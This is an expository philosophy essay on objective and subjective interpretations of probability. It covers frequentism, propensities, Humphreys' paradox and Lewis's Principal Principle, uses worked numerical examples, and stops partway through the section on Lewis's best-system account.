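# Objective and Subjective Interpretations of Probability, and Whether Agreement About Chances Is Enough

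## Credence, chance and frequency: what the dispute is about

Interpretations of probability are theories of what probability statements mean. People say that a coin has a one-half chance of landing heads, and physicists say that a radium atom has a probability of about 0.0004 of decaying within a year. Almost everyone accepts the rules for calculating with such numbers, but philosophers, statisticians and physicists disagree about what the numbers describe. On objective interpretations, they describe something about the coin or the atom, or about the run of events to which it belongs. On subjective interpretations, they describe how strongly some person expects the coin to land heads or the atom to decay.

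Someone could reject objective chance for the coin and remain undecided about the atom. The statistician David Spiegelhalter, in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist* (2024), argues that numerical probabilities are constructed from personal or collective judgment and are not properties of the world, but he excludes the subatomic world from this argument. The philosopher David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, accepted objective chances for both the coin and the atom. He counted even a coin toss as a genuine chance process, because air resistance depends partly on chemical bonds between the coin and the air that form and break by chance. He was less certain that anyone could design a toss well enough to be sure that the chance of heads was exactly one half, and he offered radioactive decay as a substitute example for readers who doubted it.

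### Three quantities that share a name

Everyday speech uses "probability" for three different things.

- A credence is a person's degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone whose credence in heads is 0.5 is exactly as confident of heads as of tails.
- A relative frequency is the share of trials in a series that had a certain outcome. If a coin lands heads 53 times in 100 tosses, the relative frequency of heads is 0.53. This is a fact about what happened, and nobody needs a theory of probability to count it.
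- A chance is a probability that belongs to the world and not to anyone's beliefs. Whether there is any such thing is the question in dispute. As Lewis describes the idea, an atom has its chance of decaying whatever anyone thinks about it, and would have it even if there were no other atoms like it.

Credence, chance and frequency can take different values at the same moment. Spiegelhalter tosses a coin, looks at it, covers it and asks his audience for their probability of heads. Most people hesitate and then say "50–50". Their credence is still 0.5, but the coin has landed, so a believer in chance would say that the chance of heads is now either 0 or 1.

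A person's credence can differ from every value they think the chance might have. Lewis imagines someone who is 27% confident that the chance of heads is 0.5, 22% confident that it is 0.35 and 51% confident that it is 0.8. Their credence in heads should be the weighted average, 0.62, although they are certain that the chance is not 0.62.

Chance and frequency can also differ. If a coin has a one-half chance of landing heads on every toss, ten tosses give exactly five heads only about a quarter of the time. Lewis used this to argue that chance is not the same as frequency, because a series of tosses has some chance of producing any frequency of heads, including one far from the chance of heads on each toss.

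A frequency estimate is a person's expected value for a relative frequency they do not yet know. It is the average of the possible frequencies, weighted by the person's credence in each. Suppose someone is about to see two coin tosses and has credence 1/4 in no heads, 1/2 in one head and 1/4 in two. Their estimate of the frequency of heads is (1/4 × 0) + (1/2 × 0.5) + (1/4 × 1) = 0.5. The estimate depends on the person's credences, but anyone can count the actual frequency after the tosses.

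### The rules of probability

The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published the standard rules of probability in 1933. For a finite number of outcomes, there are three. No probability is less than 0. Something that is certain to happen has probability 1. If two outcomes cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. For a fair die, each face has probability 1/6, so the probability of an even number is 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/2.

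A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another. To find it, divide the probability that both are true by the probability of the condition:

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B), where P(B) is greater than 0.

The probability that the die shows 1, given that it shows an odd number, is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. Bayes' rule follows from this definition by simple algebra. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

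P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E).

Suppose a stranger produces a coin, and an observer thinks it is either fair or two-headed. The observer is trusting and starts with a credence of 0.9 that the coin is fair, which is called the observer's prior. The coin then lands heads three times in a row, which has probability 1/8 if the coin is fair and 1 if it is two-headed. The total probability of three heads is therefore (0.9 × 1/8) + (0.1 × 1) = 0.2125, and the new credence that the coin is fair is 0.1125 / 0.2125, or about 0.53. A more suspicious observer who starts at 0.5 ends at about 0.11 after the same three tosses.

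Both observers have calculated correctly. The axioms don't determine which of them had the better prior, or what probability is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out that lengths, areas and masses also obey the axioms once they are scaled to total 1, though nobody considers them probabilities. Relative frequencies obey the axioms too.

Using Bayes' rule to revise one's credences also requires an assumption that algebra doesn't supply. The usual advice is to replace the old credence with the old credence conditional on the evidence, which assumes that the evidence is everything one has learned. *Logic of subjective probability* (Vovk 2023) gives a case where this assumption fails. A national weather service may record only whether each day was wet or dry, but its forecasters also receive data from almost 200 stations, so nobody could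 work out their next forecast from the rain record alone.

### Three meanings of "objective"

Much of the argument about whether probabilities are objective goes wrong because "objective" has at least three meanings.

In the strongest sense, a probability is objective if it is independent of all minds. A relative frequency is how often a kind of event occurs in a reference class (the collection of cases used for comparison). *Objective Probability* (2013) treats statements about relative frequencies as objective in the strongest sense because their truth depends neither on what anyone believes nor on what the evidence supports. Chances, if they exist, are also objective in this sense.

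"Objective" can also mean "the same for every rational person with the same evidence". The same paper calls its own probabilities objective because they are determined by the evidence rather than by the individual, much as the premises of an argument determine what follows from them. Such a probability may change whenever the evidence changes, so it is not a property of the coin.

It is hard to show that evidence always picks out one number. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If nothing else is known, there are at least three ways to assign a probability to a cube's side being at most half a foot. Spreading probability evenly over the possible side lengths gives 1/2. Spreading it evenly over face areas gives 1/4, because such a cube has faces of at most a quarter of a square foot. Spreading it evenly over volumes gives 1/8.

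The weakest meaning of "objective" is agreement among the people concerned. Gelman and Hennig (2015), in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, propose that statisticians drop the word "objectivity" and speak separately of transparency, consensus, impartiality and correspondence to observable reality. They list consensus and correspondence to reality as different virtues, and an analysis can have one without the other. *Physical, subjective and analogical probability* (2022) draws a related distinction between personal and communal subjective probability.

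A probability that the members of a group share is usually called intersubjective. Vovk declines to call such probabilities objective, since the quality of a group's predictions can drop suddenly for many reasons. He thinks better of what he calls impersonal probabilities, which come from a written rule that anyone can apply. For example, a rule in genetics gives the son of a woman who carries the gene for red-green colour blindness a probability of 1/2 of being colour-blind. Vovk thinks such rules come close to being objective once people have seriously tried to refute them and failed.

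Credence and chance can differ widely. Spiegelhalter sometimes asks an audience for the probability that a coin will land heads, without telling them that it has two heads. The audience agrees on 50–50, which may well be the right response to what they have seen, but the chance of heads, if there are chances, is 1.

### What people want chance for

We can make progress without first defining chance by asking what the notion is for. Bradley (2017), in *Are objective chances compatible with determinism?*, does this and collects thirteen properties that writers have ascribed to chance. Five roles, most of them on his list, matter most to whether agreement could replace chance.

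1. Chance should guide credence. Someone who knows that the chance of heads is 0.5, and knows nothing else that bears on the outcome, should have credence 0.5 in heads. Lewis named this rule the Principal Principle. The condition about other information matters: if a reliable witness reports that the coin has already landed heads, credence should rise to nearly 1, whatever the chance was before the toss.

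2. Chances should be learnable from frequencies. If a coin lands heads 86 times in 100 tosses, that is strong evidence against a chance of 0.5, since a fair coin would do as well or better less than once in a trillion such series. Antony Eagle, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Basic Principles About Chance*, notes what would follow if frequencies placed no constraint on chances. People could then keep any opinion about the present chances, whatever evidence came in.

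3. Chances should explain why frequencies are stable. In a sample of a million radium atoms, roughly 400 decay in a year, and the number the next year is about the same. This looks like something in need of an explanation, and a chance of 0.0004 for each atom seems to provide one. *A Naturalist’s Guide to Objective Chance* (2022) puts so much weight on this job that it recommends accepting probabilities that do it even if they turn out to be metaphysically strange and unlike anything else.

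4. Chance should apply to single cases. *A Modest Proposal About Chance* contrasts the general probability that a roll of two fair dice comes up double six with the probability that this roll, of these dice, today, does so. Frequencies supply the general figure more readily than the particular one. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, asks for the risk that a student named Karl will fail his statistics examination. One could use the share of his other examinations that Karl has failed, or the share of other students who fail statistics. Both are sensible, and they will usually differ.

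5. A chance should be something about which everyone could be mistaken. Bradley compares chance with length. If a rod has a certain length, it has that length even when everyone who has measured it used a faulty ruler. Likewise, if radium atoms have a chance of decaying, every physicist alive could have the wrong figure for it.

In *Deterministic Chance?*, Schaffer also requires chance to connect in the right way with possibility, time, the laws of nature and causation. He concludes that a deterministic world, one whose past and laws fix everything that happens, has no chances except 0 and 1. Bradley more cautiously suspects that there are several related concepts of chance, and he treats some of the contested requirements, such as the rule that past events have a chance of 0 or 1, as features of one concept or another.

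The main views differ on what fills these roles. Some identify chance with a frequency or with a physical tendency, called a propensity. The best-system account treats chance as part of the best summary of the world's whole history. Personalism, the view of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, holds that all probabilities are the coherent credences of particular people, and QBism applies this to quantum theory. De Finetti's slogan was "probability does not exist". Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “Probability Does Not Exist”*, complains that readers routinely take this as a denial of probability itself, when de Finetti rejected only the idea that probability is an objective property of the world.

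### The agreement proposal

A more modest position holds that talk of chance does not require an objective property, so long as informed people agree, or would come to agree, on the best estimates of frequencies. On this view, to say that the chance of heads is one half is to report or predict agreement about how often such coins land heads.

Someone who believes in chance may say that physicists agree about radium because radium atoms really do have a certain chance of decaying, and the physicists have found out what it is. A defender of the proposal replies that the agreement is enough by itself to do all five jobs. The two sides can therefore accept all the same facts about who agrees with whom and still disagree about whether agreement is enough.

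The proposal comes in three strengths.

Actual agreement is the claim that the members of a certain group give the same frequency estimates for a certain kind of trial, or estimates that differ too little to matter. One can check this by asking them. Physicists use practically the same figure for radium decay, and nearly everyone gives one half for an ordinary coin. The claim covers only that group at that time.

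Agreement after shared evidence means that enough common evidence would bring people's estimates within any chosen margin of each other, however far apart their priors are. The two observers of the stranger's coin are a small example. Before the first toss, the trusting one expects 55% of future tosses to land heads and the suspicious one expects 75%. If they watch ten tosses and all land heads, both estimates rise above 99%, and the gap between them shrinks from 20 percentage points to less than half a point.

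Agreement among tested forecasters is the claim that people whose forecasts pass testing must agree, whatever their priors and however they reach their forecasts. If one forecaster announces 0.5 for every toss of a coin and another announces 0.9, the frequency of heads after a thousand tosses cannot be close to both figures, so at least one of them does poorly on this test. Vovk gives the general claim in terms of a gambler who bets against both forecasters at the odds each announces. If their forecasts stay far apart, the gambler can grow rich at the expense of at least one of them. Dawid reaches a similar conclusion by comparing forecasts with frequencies. If two forecasters use the same information, and each one's forecasts match the frequencies in every subseries that one could pick out using that information, then the difference between their forecasts must shrink to zero in the long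 run.

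## Chance as a frequency or as a physical tendency

Testing forecasts against frequencies suggests a simple theory, which frequency theorists accept, that the chance of heads is the frequency of heads. Propensity theorists hold that chance is a physical tendency of the coin, or of the coin together with whatever tosses it, and that this tendency produces the frequencies. In both kinds of theory, chance does not depend on what anyone believes.

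### Counting what happened

The simplest frequency theory, finite frequentism, equates the probability of an attribute in a finite reference class with the share of the class that actually has the attribute. In the nineteenth century, the English logician John Venn discussed the proportion of boys and girls among births and concluded that "probability is nothing but that proportion". Many scientists still assume this definition without stating it. It has the advantage that anyone can find a probability by counting.

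However, the probabilities it gives are unstable. Suárez, in *Philosophy of Probability and Statistical Modelling*, imagines a coin that lands heads 22 times in 50 tosses, which makes the probability of heads 0.44. Another 50 tosses produce 20 heads, and the probability over all 100 tosses falls to 0.42, although nothing about the coin has changed.

The philosopher Alan Hájek collected fifteen arguments against finite frequentism in *"Mises Redux" – Redux* (1997), and he repeats several of them in his entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose someone tosses a coin 1,001 times and then melts it down. Heads cannot make up exactly half of 1,001 tosses, so finite frequentism implies that the coin was biased, however carefully its maker balanced it. It also implies that a coin tossed only once has a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, and that a coin nobody ever tosses has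 no probability of heads at all, even though a coin nobody ever measures still has a diameter.

Single cases cause the same trouble in physics. Suppose only one atom of some radioactive kind ever exists. Physicists would describe its decay with a smooth curve that gives a probability for every stretch of time. A finite frequentist has only that atom to count, and must conclude that its probability of decaying at the exact moment it did was 1.

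Finite frequentism also yields probabilities where there seem to be none. Hájek belongs to a class made up of himself, the Eiffel Tower, Mount Everest and the southernmost sandcastle on Santa Monica Beach. Half of its members are under seven feet tall, but it would be strange to conclude that Hájek has a probability of 1/2 of being under seven feet tall.

The odd-number argument reflects Lewis's point that a frequency can differ from the chance. If the frequency were the chance, a misleading run of tosses would be impossible.

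### Von Mises's collectives

The mathematician Richard von Mises tried to remove these difficulties by considering endless series. As a series of tosses continues, the relative frequency of heads may settle down towards some number. That number is the limiting relative frequency if, for any margin one chooses, there is a point in the series after which the frequency never again differs from it by more than that margin. In symbols, where n(H) is the number of heads in the first n tosses,

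P(H) = the limit of n(H)/n as n grows without end.

Von Mises applied this definition only to what he called collectives. A collective is an infinite sequence of outcomes that meets two conditions.

1. Convergence: every attribute has a limiting relative frequency in the sequence.
2. Randomness: no rule for selecting places changes that limit. The rule may use the position of a toss and the results of earlier tosses, but not the result of the toss itself.

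An endlessly alternating sequence of heads and tails, starting with heads, meets the convergence condition, since the frequency of heads approaches 1/2. It is not a collective, because selecting every odd-numbered toss gives only heads. In a collective, a gambler who bets on heads only after three tails in a row wins the same share of bets in the long run as one who bets on heads every time. The logician Alonzo Church later made the idea of a selection rule precise by admitting only rules that a computer could carry out. The requirement that such selections leave the frequency unchanged resembles the demand that forecasts match the frequencies in every subseries that a forecaster could pick out in advance.

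On this theory, probabilities exist only relative to a collective. Von Mises accepted that single events therefore have none, although people want a theory of chance to cover them. He wrote that the phrase "probability of death", when it refers to one person, "has no meaning at all for us". The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that the theory excludes more than he admitted, because a million people are not an infinite sequence and so have no probabilities either. Von Mises regarded collectives as idealisations of real series, like the frictionless planes that physicists use to study real ones.

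Limiting frequencies, unlike finite ones, depend on the order of the outcomes. When the whole numbers are in their usual order, the limiting frequency of even numbers is 1/2. If they are listed instead as 1, 3, 5, 2, 7, 9, 11, 4 and so on, with an even number in every fourth place, every number still appears exactly once, but the limiting frequency of even numbers is 1/4. Rearranging the results of an endless series of coin tosses can likewise produce any limit from 0 to 1. The order in which the tosses happened is a natural one to use, but Hájek points out that it is not always the only natural order. If someone tosses a coin on a train that shunts back and forth, the order of the tosses from west to east may differ from their order in time.

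A more serious objection is that nobody tosses a coin for ever. The limiting frequency must therefore be the one that would result if the tosses never ended. This version of the theory is called hypothetical frequentism. There is probably no fact about what that frequency would be. The coin would have to never wear out, in a world quite unlike ours, and even then a fair coin could produce any sequence, including heads every time. Arguing that the frequency would settle at 1/2 because the coin is fair is circular, since it relies on the chance that the frequency is supposed to define.

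Hypothetical frequentism also makes chances hard to learn, because it hardly ties them to what people can observe. Any finite run of outcomes is compatible with any limit. For example, an endless series can begin with a million heads and still have a limiting frequency of 0.5. Finite frequentism has the opposite problem of tying chances too closely to what people can observe. The philosopher Jer Steeger, who defends a role for hypothetical frequencies, reports a rough consensus among philosophers of probability that frequentism fails as an account of what probabilities are.

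### One person, several death rates

Both versions of frequentism face the reference class problem. Suppose Anna is sixty, smokes, and swims every day. In her country, 1% of sixty-year-olds die within a year. Among sixty-year-olds who smoke the figure is 2%, and among those who swim every day it is 0.5%. Anna belongs to all three groups, so if her chance of dying within a year is a frequency, it is unclear which frequency it is.

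Sixty-year-olds who both smoke and swim every day seem a sensible group to compare Anna with, but her job, family history and blood pressure might also matter. Each added detail makes the group smaller and its death rate less reliable as a guide. Eventually the group contains only Anna, and its death rate is 0 or 1.

Von Mises would have said that each figure is correct for its own collective and that there is no further question about Anna. This may satisfy an insurer with many thousands of customers, but it doesn't help Anna, who wants to know how worried to be. The case also matters for the proposal that agreement can replace chance. Anna's doctors may agree on all three death rates and still disagree about her, because the rates don't determine which one to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that other interpretations of probability arguably face versions of the same problem, so the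 problem is not a decisive reason to prefer one of them.

### Frequencies within a margin of error

Frequentism still has defenders. In *A unified interpretation of probability*, Vervoort (2026) keeps von Mises's central idea but drops the infinite sequences. On his definition, an experiment has a probability only if one can repeat it under the same conditions and the frequency of each outcome then stays within some margin of a constant number. The probability of an outcome is its frequency in a long enough series, to within that margin. The margin typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of trials, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many trials.

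This greatly weakens the odd-number argument. If a coin lands heads 501 times in 1,001 tosses, the frequency is about 0.5005. That differs from 0.5 by far less than the variation expected in so short a series, so we need not conclude that the coin was biased.

Vervoort emphasizes the conditions of the experiment, which he divides into the object under test, whatever starts each trial, and whatever registers the result. In a throw of a die, these are the die, the hand and the table. Glue on the table can change the frequencies as much as a weight in the die can. He describes experiments in which physicists made oil droplets move across a vibrating film of oil. The droplets produced stable frequencies only for certain droplet sizes and vibration settings, and slight changes could make them move erratically. In his view, the erratic droplets have no probabilities, and neither does the number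 of cars parked in a street if changes such as new shops keep shifting the frequencies.

He answers the objection about order by counting trials in the order in which the experiment produced them. To the complaint about endless tosses, he replies that physicists rely on similar hypothetical statements all the time. Textbooks define the electric field at a point by the force that would act on a small charge placed there, and hardly anyone objects. On the reference class problem, he holds that a probability belongs to a fully described experiment, so different descriptions can yield different probabilities without conflict.

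The reply about order is convincing, and the comparison with electric fields has some force. The answer to the reference class problem is less satisfying. It is essentially von Mises's answer, and it explains why Anna's three figures differ but not which one she should use.

Deciding what counts as repeating the same experiment is also difficult. Vervoort says conditions are identical insofar as a stable pattern of frequencies emerges from them. If that is the test, nobody can explain the stable pattern by saying the conditions were identical.

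A long misleading series is also a problem. A fair coin could land heads in 60% of 10,000 tosses. Vervoort would look for a hidden cause, such as a change in how someone tossed the coin, and in practice he would be right to, because such a series is extremely improbable for a fair coin. But that judgment already relies on a probability that is not the frequency in the series.

### Popper's propensities

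The American philosopher Charles Peirce began as a frequency theorist but later changed his mind. In 1910 he wrote that a die has a "would-be", a property rather like a person's habit. A habit shows in what someone does over time but is not the list of their actions. Likewise, the die's "would-be" shows in a long series of throws but is not the frequency of results in that series.

Karl Popper developed a similar view in the 1950s, after earlier work on the frequency theory, and called the tendencies propensities. His main reason came from quantum physics, where people assign probabilities to single events, such as the decay of a particular radium atom within the next 1,600 years. He also drew on the two-slit experiment, in which particles pass through a screen with two openings and build up a striped pattern. He took the interference between the two paths as a sign that probabilities are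 "physically real" and can affect one another, like forces.

Popper disagreed with Peirce, who placed propensities in the die itself. Popper pointed out that a loaded die might have a probability of 1/4 of showing a six on Earth but close to 1/6 where gravity is very weak, because the load would have little effect there. He concluded that the propensity belongs to the whole arrangement of die, thrower and surroundings. This part of his theory is very close to Vervoort's emphasis on experimental conditions.

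Gillies (2000), in *Varieties of propensity*, distinguishes two kinds of propensity theory that people tend to conflate. In a long-run theory, a propensity is a tendency of repeatable conditions to produce certain frequencies in a long series of trials. In a single-case theory, it is a tendency to produce a particular result on a particular occasion.

The number 1/6 has a different meaning in each theory. For a long-run theorist, a fair die has a very strong tendency, close to the maximum, to produce threes in about a sixth of a long series of throws. Here 1/6 is the frequency the die tends to produce, rather than the strength of the tendency. For a single-case theorist such as Ronald Giere, the die has a weak tendency to show a three on the next throw, and 1/6 measures the strength of that tendency.

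Popper first held a long-run theory of propensities. Critics found it hard to distinguish from von Mises's theory, since it defined propensities by the limiting frequencies they would produce. Gillies avoids infinite series by requiring only that the frequencies in a long series be approximately equal to the probabilities. This makes propensities testable, but it gives no objective chance for a single toss. Suárez reports that Gillies uses credences for single tosses instead. Gillies therefore agrees with subjectivists that the probability of the next toss is a degree of belief, but he still holds that the coin has an objective propensity.

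Single-case theorists can ascribe a chance to the next toss even if nobody ever tosses the coin again, but they have to explain how this chance relates to frequencies. They can appeal to the law of large numbers. If each of 10,000 independent tosses has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, the frequency of heads has a probability of more than 99.99% of falling between 0.48 and 0.52. But this second probability is also a propensity, so it doesn't help someone who doesn't already understand what a propensity of 0.5 is.

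Gillies objects that single-case propensities are "metaphysical rather than scientific", because nobody can test statements about them. Other critics find the whole notion of propensity empty, like the explanation, mocked by Molière, that opium puts people to sleep because it has a power to cause sleep. Giere compares propensities with electric charge, but the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock doubts the comparison. Physicists discovered by experiment that charge comes in two varieties and that like charges repel, but it is hard to think of an experiment that would show whether propensities add up in the way that probabilities do.

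Vervoort thinks that propensities add nothing to a careful frequency theory. He finds no important difference between the probability that this die will show a six and the probability that this atom will decay within an hour. Physicists check both by making many trials. He considers it a metaphor to say that a single atom has a probability of decaying, one that gets its meaning from the frequency of decay among many atoms. He suspects that people like the word "propensity" because it gives the impression that something in nature creates probabilities.

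The best answer to this is that frequencies need to be explained. Half of a sample of radium-226 decays in about 1,600 years, and half of a sample of radium-225 in about 15 days. Suárez argues that physicists explain such differences by the chances of decay, which follow from the structure of the nuclei. If the chance of decay were only the frequency of decay, it could not explain that frequency.

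Vervoort agrees that there is something to explain. He says that experimenters all measure the same probabilities because probability is an objective feature of physical systems, and he accepts that this feature exists when nobody is looking. He would call it objective chance, though he notes that some people prefer "propensity". His dispute with long-run propensity theorists is therefore narrower than it first appears, and his main disagreement is with those who believe in propensities for single events.

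### Humphreys' paradox

The best-known objection to propensities is that some probabilities are of a cause given its effect, which is the wrong direction for a physical tendency. Suppose a factory has two machines. One makes 800 items a day, of which 1% are defective, and the other makes 200 items a day, of which 2% are defective. Someone picks an item at random from the day's output and finds that it is defective. What is the probability that it came from the first machine?

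The first machine makes 8 defective items a day and the second makes 4, so the answer is 8/12, or 2/3. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

P(first machine given defective) = (0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.2) = 0.008 / 0.012 = 2/3.

It makes sense to say that the first machine has a tendency of 0.01 to produce a defective item, but not that a defective item has a tendency of 2/3 to have come from the first machine. The item either came from that machine or it didn't, and nothing about it now tends towards one history or the other. In general, causes have tendencies to produce their effects, but not the reverse. Yet the rules of probability let us reverse a conditional probability whenever the relevant probabilities exist. So it seems that propensities are not probabilities, or at least that not all probabilities are propensities.

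The philosopher Paul Humphreys turned this observation into a formal contradiction in 1985, and he returned to it in *Some Considerations on Conditional Chances*. His example was a photon that may reach a half-silvered mirror and, if it does, may pass through. Suppose the photon starts with a propensity of 0.5 to reach the mirror. It cannot pass through without reaching the mirror first, so Bayes' rule gives a probability of 1 that it reached the mirror, given that it passed through. But a later event cannot affect an earlier propensity, so the photon's initial propensity to reach the mirror was 0.5 whatever it did afterwards. The propensity to reach the mirror, given that the photon passes through, therefore seems to be both 1 and 0.5.

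Humphreys finds that replacing the principle about later events with either of two other versions also leads to contradictions. The versions are easiest to compare in the factory example. Suppose that a chance device sends each item to the first machine with a propensity of 0.8. What was an item's propensity to go to the first machine, given that it later proved defective?

- If later events leave earlier propensities unchanged, the answer is 0.8.
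- If a conditional propensity measures the causal influence of one event on another, the answer is 0, because a defect has no influence on which machine made the item.
- If we consider the situation once the defect exists, the answer is either 0 or 1, since by then the item's origin is settled.

None of these is 2/3. In *Can There Be a Realist Single-Case Interpretation of Probability?*, Milne argues more generally that, except in special circumstances, nobody who believes in real single-case probabilities can make sense of conditional ones.

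Several philosophers have replied that the propensity does not belong to the item. David Miller and Christopher McCurdy hold that a conditional propensity belongs to the whole set-up at the start. Before the device assigns an item, the factory has a propensity of 0.008 to make that item on the first machine and make it defective, and a propensity of 0.012 to make it defective on either machine. Dividing the first by the second gives a conditional propensity of 2/3, and no tendency has to work backwards in time.

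Humphreys concedes that this is plausible for the photon, but he argues that it fails in other cases with the same structure. He also thinks it saves the rules of probability but gives up what made propensities interesting. The factory has a tendency to make defective items, and it has a tendency to make them on the first machine. The ratio of the two, 2/3, is a useful number, but it is hard to see what it is a tendency to do.

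Gillies gives a long-run version of the same reply. The relevant conditions are that someone runs the factory, picks out a defective item and notes which machine made it. Anyone who repeats this many times will find that about two-thirds of the defective items came from the first machine. So the procedure has a propensity to produce that frequency, and the individual item needs no tendency. This seems to resolve the factory example, but Suárez argues in *A critique of empiricist propensity theories* that Gillies remains exposed to a variant of the paradox because he still identifies propensities with probabilities.

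Part of the confusion may come from notation. *Conditional probabilities and Humphreys' Paradox* distinguishes several uses of the expression "the probability of A given B", and the paradox arises from confusing two of them. B can be another event, in which case the expression means the probability of both events divided by the probability of B. B can also be the set-up in which A has its probability, as in "the probability of heads given a toss". Bayes' rule applies to the event reading but not to the set-up reading, so if "given the first machine" describes a set-up, we have no grounds for swapping A and B.

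Other philosophers have changed the mathematics. James Fetzer and Donald Nute proposed a calculus of causal tendencies that differs considerably from Kolmogorov's. Alfréd Rényi's system is a less drastic option, and it allows a conditional probability to exist without its reverse. But Aidan Lyon has argued that all the standard systems, including Rényi's, sometimes require a conditional probability for pairs of events that have no tendency to bring each other about.

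In *Propensities and pragmatism*, Suárez traces the paradox to the identification of propensities with probabilities. He rejects that identification and recommends a return to Peirce. He now distinguishes three things. A propensity is a physical property of a system, such as the structure of a nucleus, that determines which outcomes are possible. A single-case chance is the probability of one of those outcomes. A frequency is what experimenters observe in a series of trials. Propensities explain chances, and chances explain frequencies. On this view, the 2/3 in the factory example is a legitimate probability and need not correspond to any tendency.

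This resolves the paradox, but it also means that propensities do not tell us what chances are, as Popper intended them to. If a chance is neither a propensity nor a frequency, we still need to know what it is. Suárez thinks that chance cannot be defined in simpler terms and that philosophers would do better to study how scientists use chances in their models.

Frequency theorists have no such trouble with the factory, because 2/3 is the share of defective items that came from the first machine. Vervoort treats a similar example from the physicist Edwin Jaynes the same way. Ten machines each make one defective item in six, and an eleventh makes one in three. A robot picks a machine's box at random and then an item from the box, and the item is defective. The probability that it came from the eleventh machine is 1/6. Jaynes described this as the probability of a hypothesis given the data,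 but Vervoort points out that the robot could measure it by repeating the procedure and counting what share of the defective items came from that machine.

### How outcomes could tell us about chances

Suppose single-case chances exist and are basic, meaning that they don't consist in frequencies or anything else. In *De Finetti's Gambit*, Schwarz (2025) asks how anyone could find out what they are. He imagines God creating a world with indeterministic coin tosses. God turns a dial to set the chance of heads, and then chooses how each toss will land. Unless the dial is at 0 or 1, God can choose any outcomes. Even with the chance of heads at 0.9, every toss can land tails. If the dial and the outcomes are independent facts, why should we learn anything about the dial by looking at the outcomes?

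Schwarz accepts that we know how to make the inference. Suppose an observer thinks the dial is at either 0.5 or 0.8, with a credence of 1/2 in each. Ten tosses then produce eight heads and two tails. The probability of that exact series is 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098 if the dial is at 0.5, and 0.8⁸ × 0.2² ≈ 0.0067 if it is at 0.8. By Bayes' rule, the observer's credence that the dial is at 0.8 rises from 0.5 to about 0.87.

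The calculation depends on two further assumptions. One is that, once we know the chance, the result of one toss gives no information about the others, so the observer can multiply the probabilities. The other is a form of the Principal Principle: given that the chance of heads is 0.8, the observer's credence in heads is 0.8. This second assumption connects the dial with what the observer expects to see. Schwarz accepts that a believer in basic chances can adopt it without contradiction, but he thinks its justification remains a mystery.

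Frequentists cannot solve the problem by defining the chance as the frequency because, as Schwarz notes, the assumption that the tosses are independent then fails. Suppose a chance of 1/2 means that exactly five of ten tosses land heads. If the first five land heads, someone who knows the chance must be certain that the other five will land tails.

A realist, someone who believes in basic chances, could appeal to the law of large numbers. If the dial is at 0.5, a frequency of 0.8 in 10,000 tosses is extraordinarily improbable, so anyone who sees that frequency should reject 0.5. But "improbable" here means that the frequency has a very low chance, which is surprising only to someone who already expects events with low chances not to happen. Schwarz is asking why anyone should expect that. The theorem also requires the tosses to be independent and have the same chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia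 points out that nobody can know this and that it must be a postulate.

Another answer is that guiding our expectations is part of what it is to be a chance. On this view, if a dial's setting gave us no reason to expect one outcome more than another, the dial would not control chances, even if God said it did. Asking why chances should guide credence would then be like asking why poisons should be harmful. This answer explains why we call something a chance, but it doesn't show that chances exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a similar point about stipulating that propensities obey the rules of probability, comparing it to defining "witch" precisely, which doesn't show that there are any witches.

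The realist's most promising reply is that we learn about chances as we learn about other hidden causes. Physicists came to believe in atoms because atoms explained a wide range of results. God could have arranged the same results without atoms, but this kind of logical independence doesn't prevent us from learning about them. Chances are also connected to other physical facts. The chance that a radium atom will decay depends on the structure of its nucleus, so the dial is less isolated than Schwarz's story suggests.

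This reply makes the problem look more like the ordinary problem of how we learn from experience. Still, chances are unusual among hidden causes. Physicists can reject a theory of atoms if results occur that it rules out, but a chance of 0.5 rules out no series of heads and tails and can only make some series less probable than others. Even a physicist who works out the chance of decay from the structure of the nucleus relies on a theory that was accepted because it matched observed frequencies. At some point the realist has to assume, without deriving it from anything else, that we should trust chances as guides to what will happen.

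## Chance as part of the best summary of the world's history

Lewis started from the Principal Principle, his rule that chances should guide credences. He thought people have firmer opinions about this rule than about what chance is, and he rejected any account of chance that conflicts with it. His own best-system account, published fourteen years later, had trouble avoiding such a conflict.

### A questionnaire about a coin

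Lewis supports the rule with a questionnaire about a coin that someone will toss at noon. You are sure that the chance of heads is 50%, so your credence in heads should be 50% too. He then adds evidence that seems to favour heads: the coin's centre of mass is off-centre, it has landed heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses, and duplicates of it have landed heads about 90% of the time. If you are still certain that the chance is 50%, Lewis says your credence should stay at 50%, because this evidence bears on the toss only by bearing on the chance, which you have already settled. Your certainty may be unreasonable, but we can still ask what an unreasonably stubborn person should expect, just as a moral code can forbid robbery and also include a rule that robbers should rob only the rich.

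The exception is evidence that bears directly on the result, such as a witness's report. Even a vague report counts. If you learn in the afternoon that the noon toss was one of ten tosses, nine of which landed heads, your credence that it landed heads should be far above 50%.

Lewis's formula for the Principal Principle covers all these cases:

C(A given X and E) = x.

Here C is any set of credences a person could reasonably start with before having any evidence. A is an outcome, X is the statement that the chance of A at a certain time is x, and E is any further evidence that is compatible with X and admissible at that time.

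Evidence is admissible if it affects your credence in an outcome only by affecting your opinion of its chance. Lewis compares this to a murder case. Once we know that the suspect fired the gun, his fingerprints on the trigger are no further evidence of his guilt. Facts about the past are normally admissible, and so are statements about how chance depends on the past, such as "a coin with this structure has a one-half chance of landing heads". Reports of later results are inadmissible, and so is some information about later chances. For example, suppose someone enters a maze at 11:00, chooses each turn by tossing a coin, and has a 42% chance of reaching the centre by noon. If they learned at the entrance that their chance at 11:30 would be only 26%, they would know that they were about to have bad luck.

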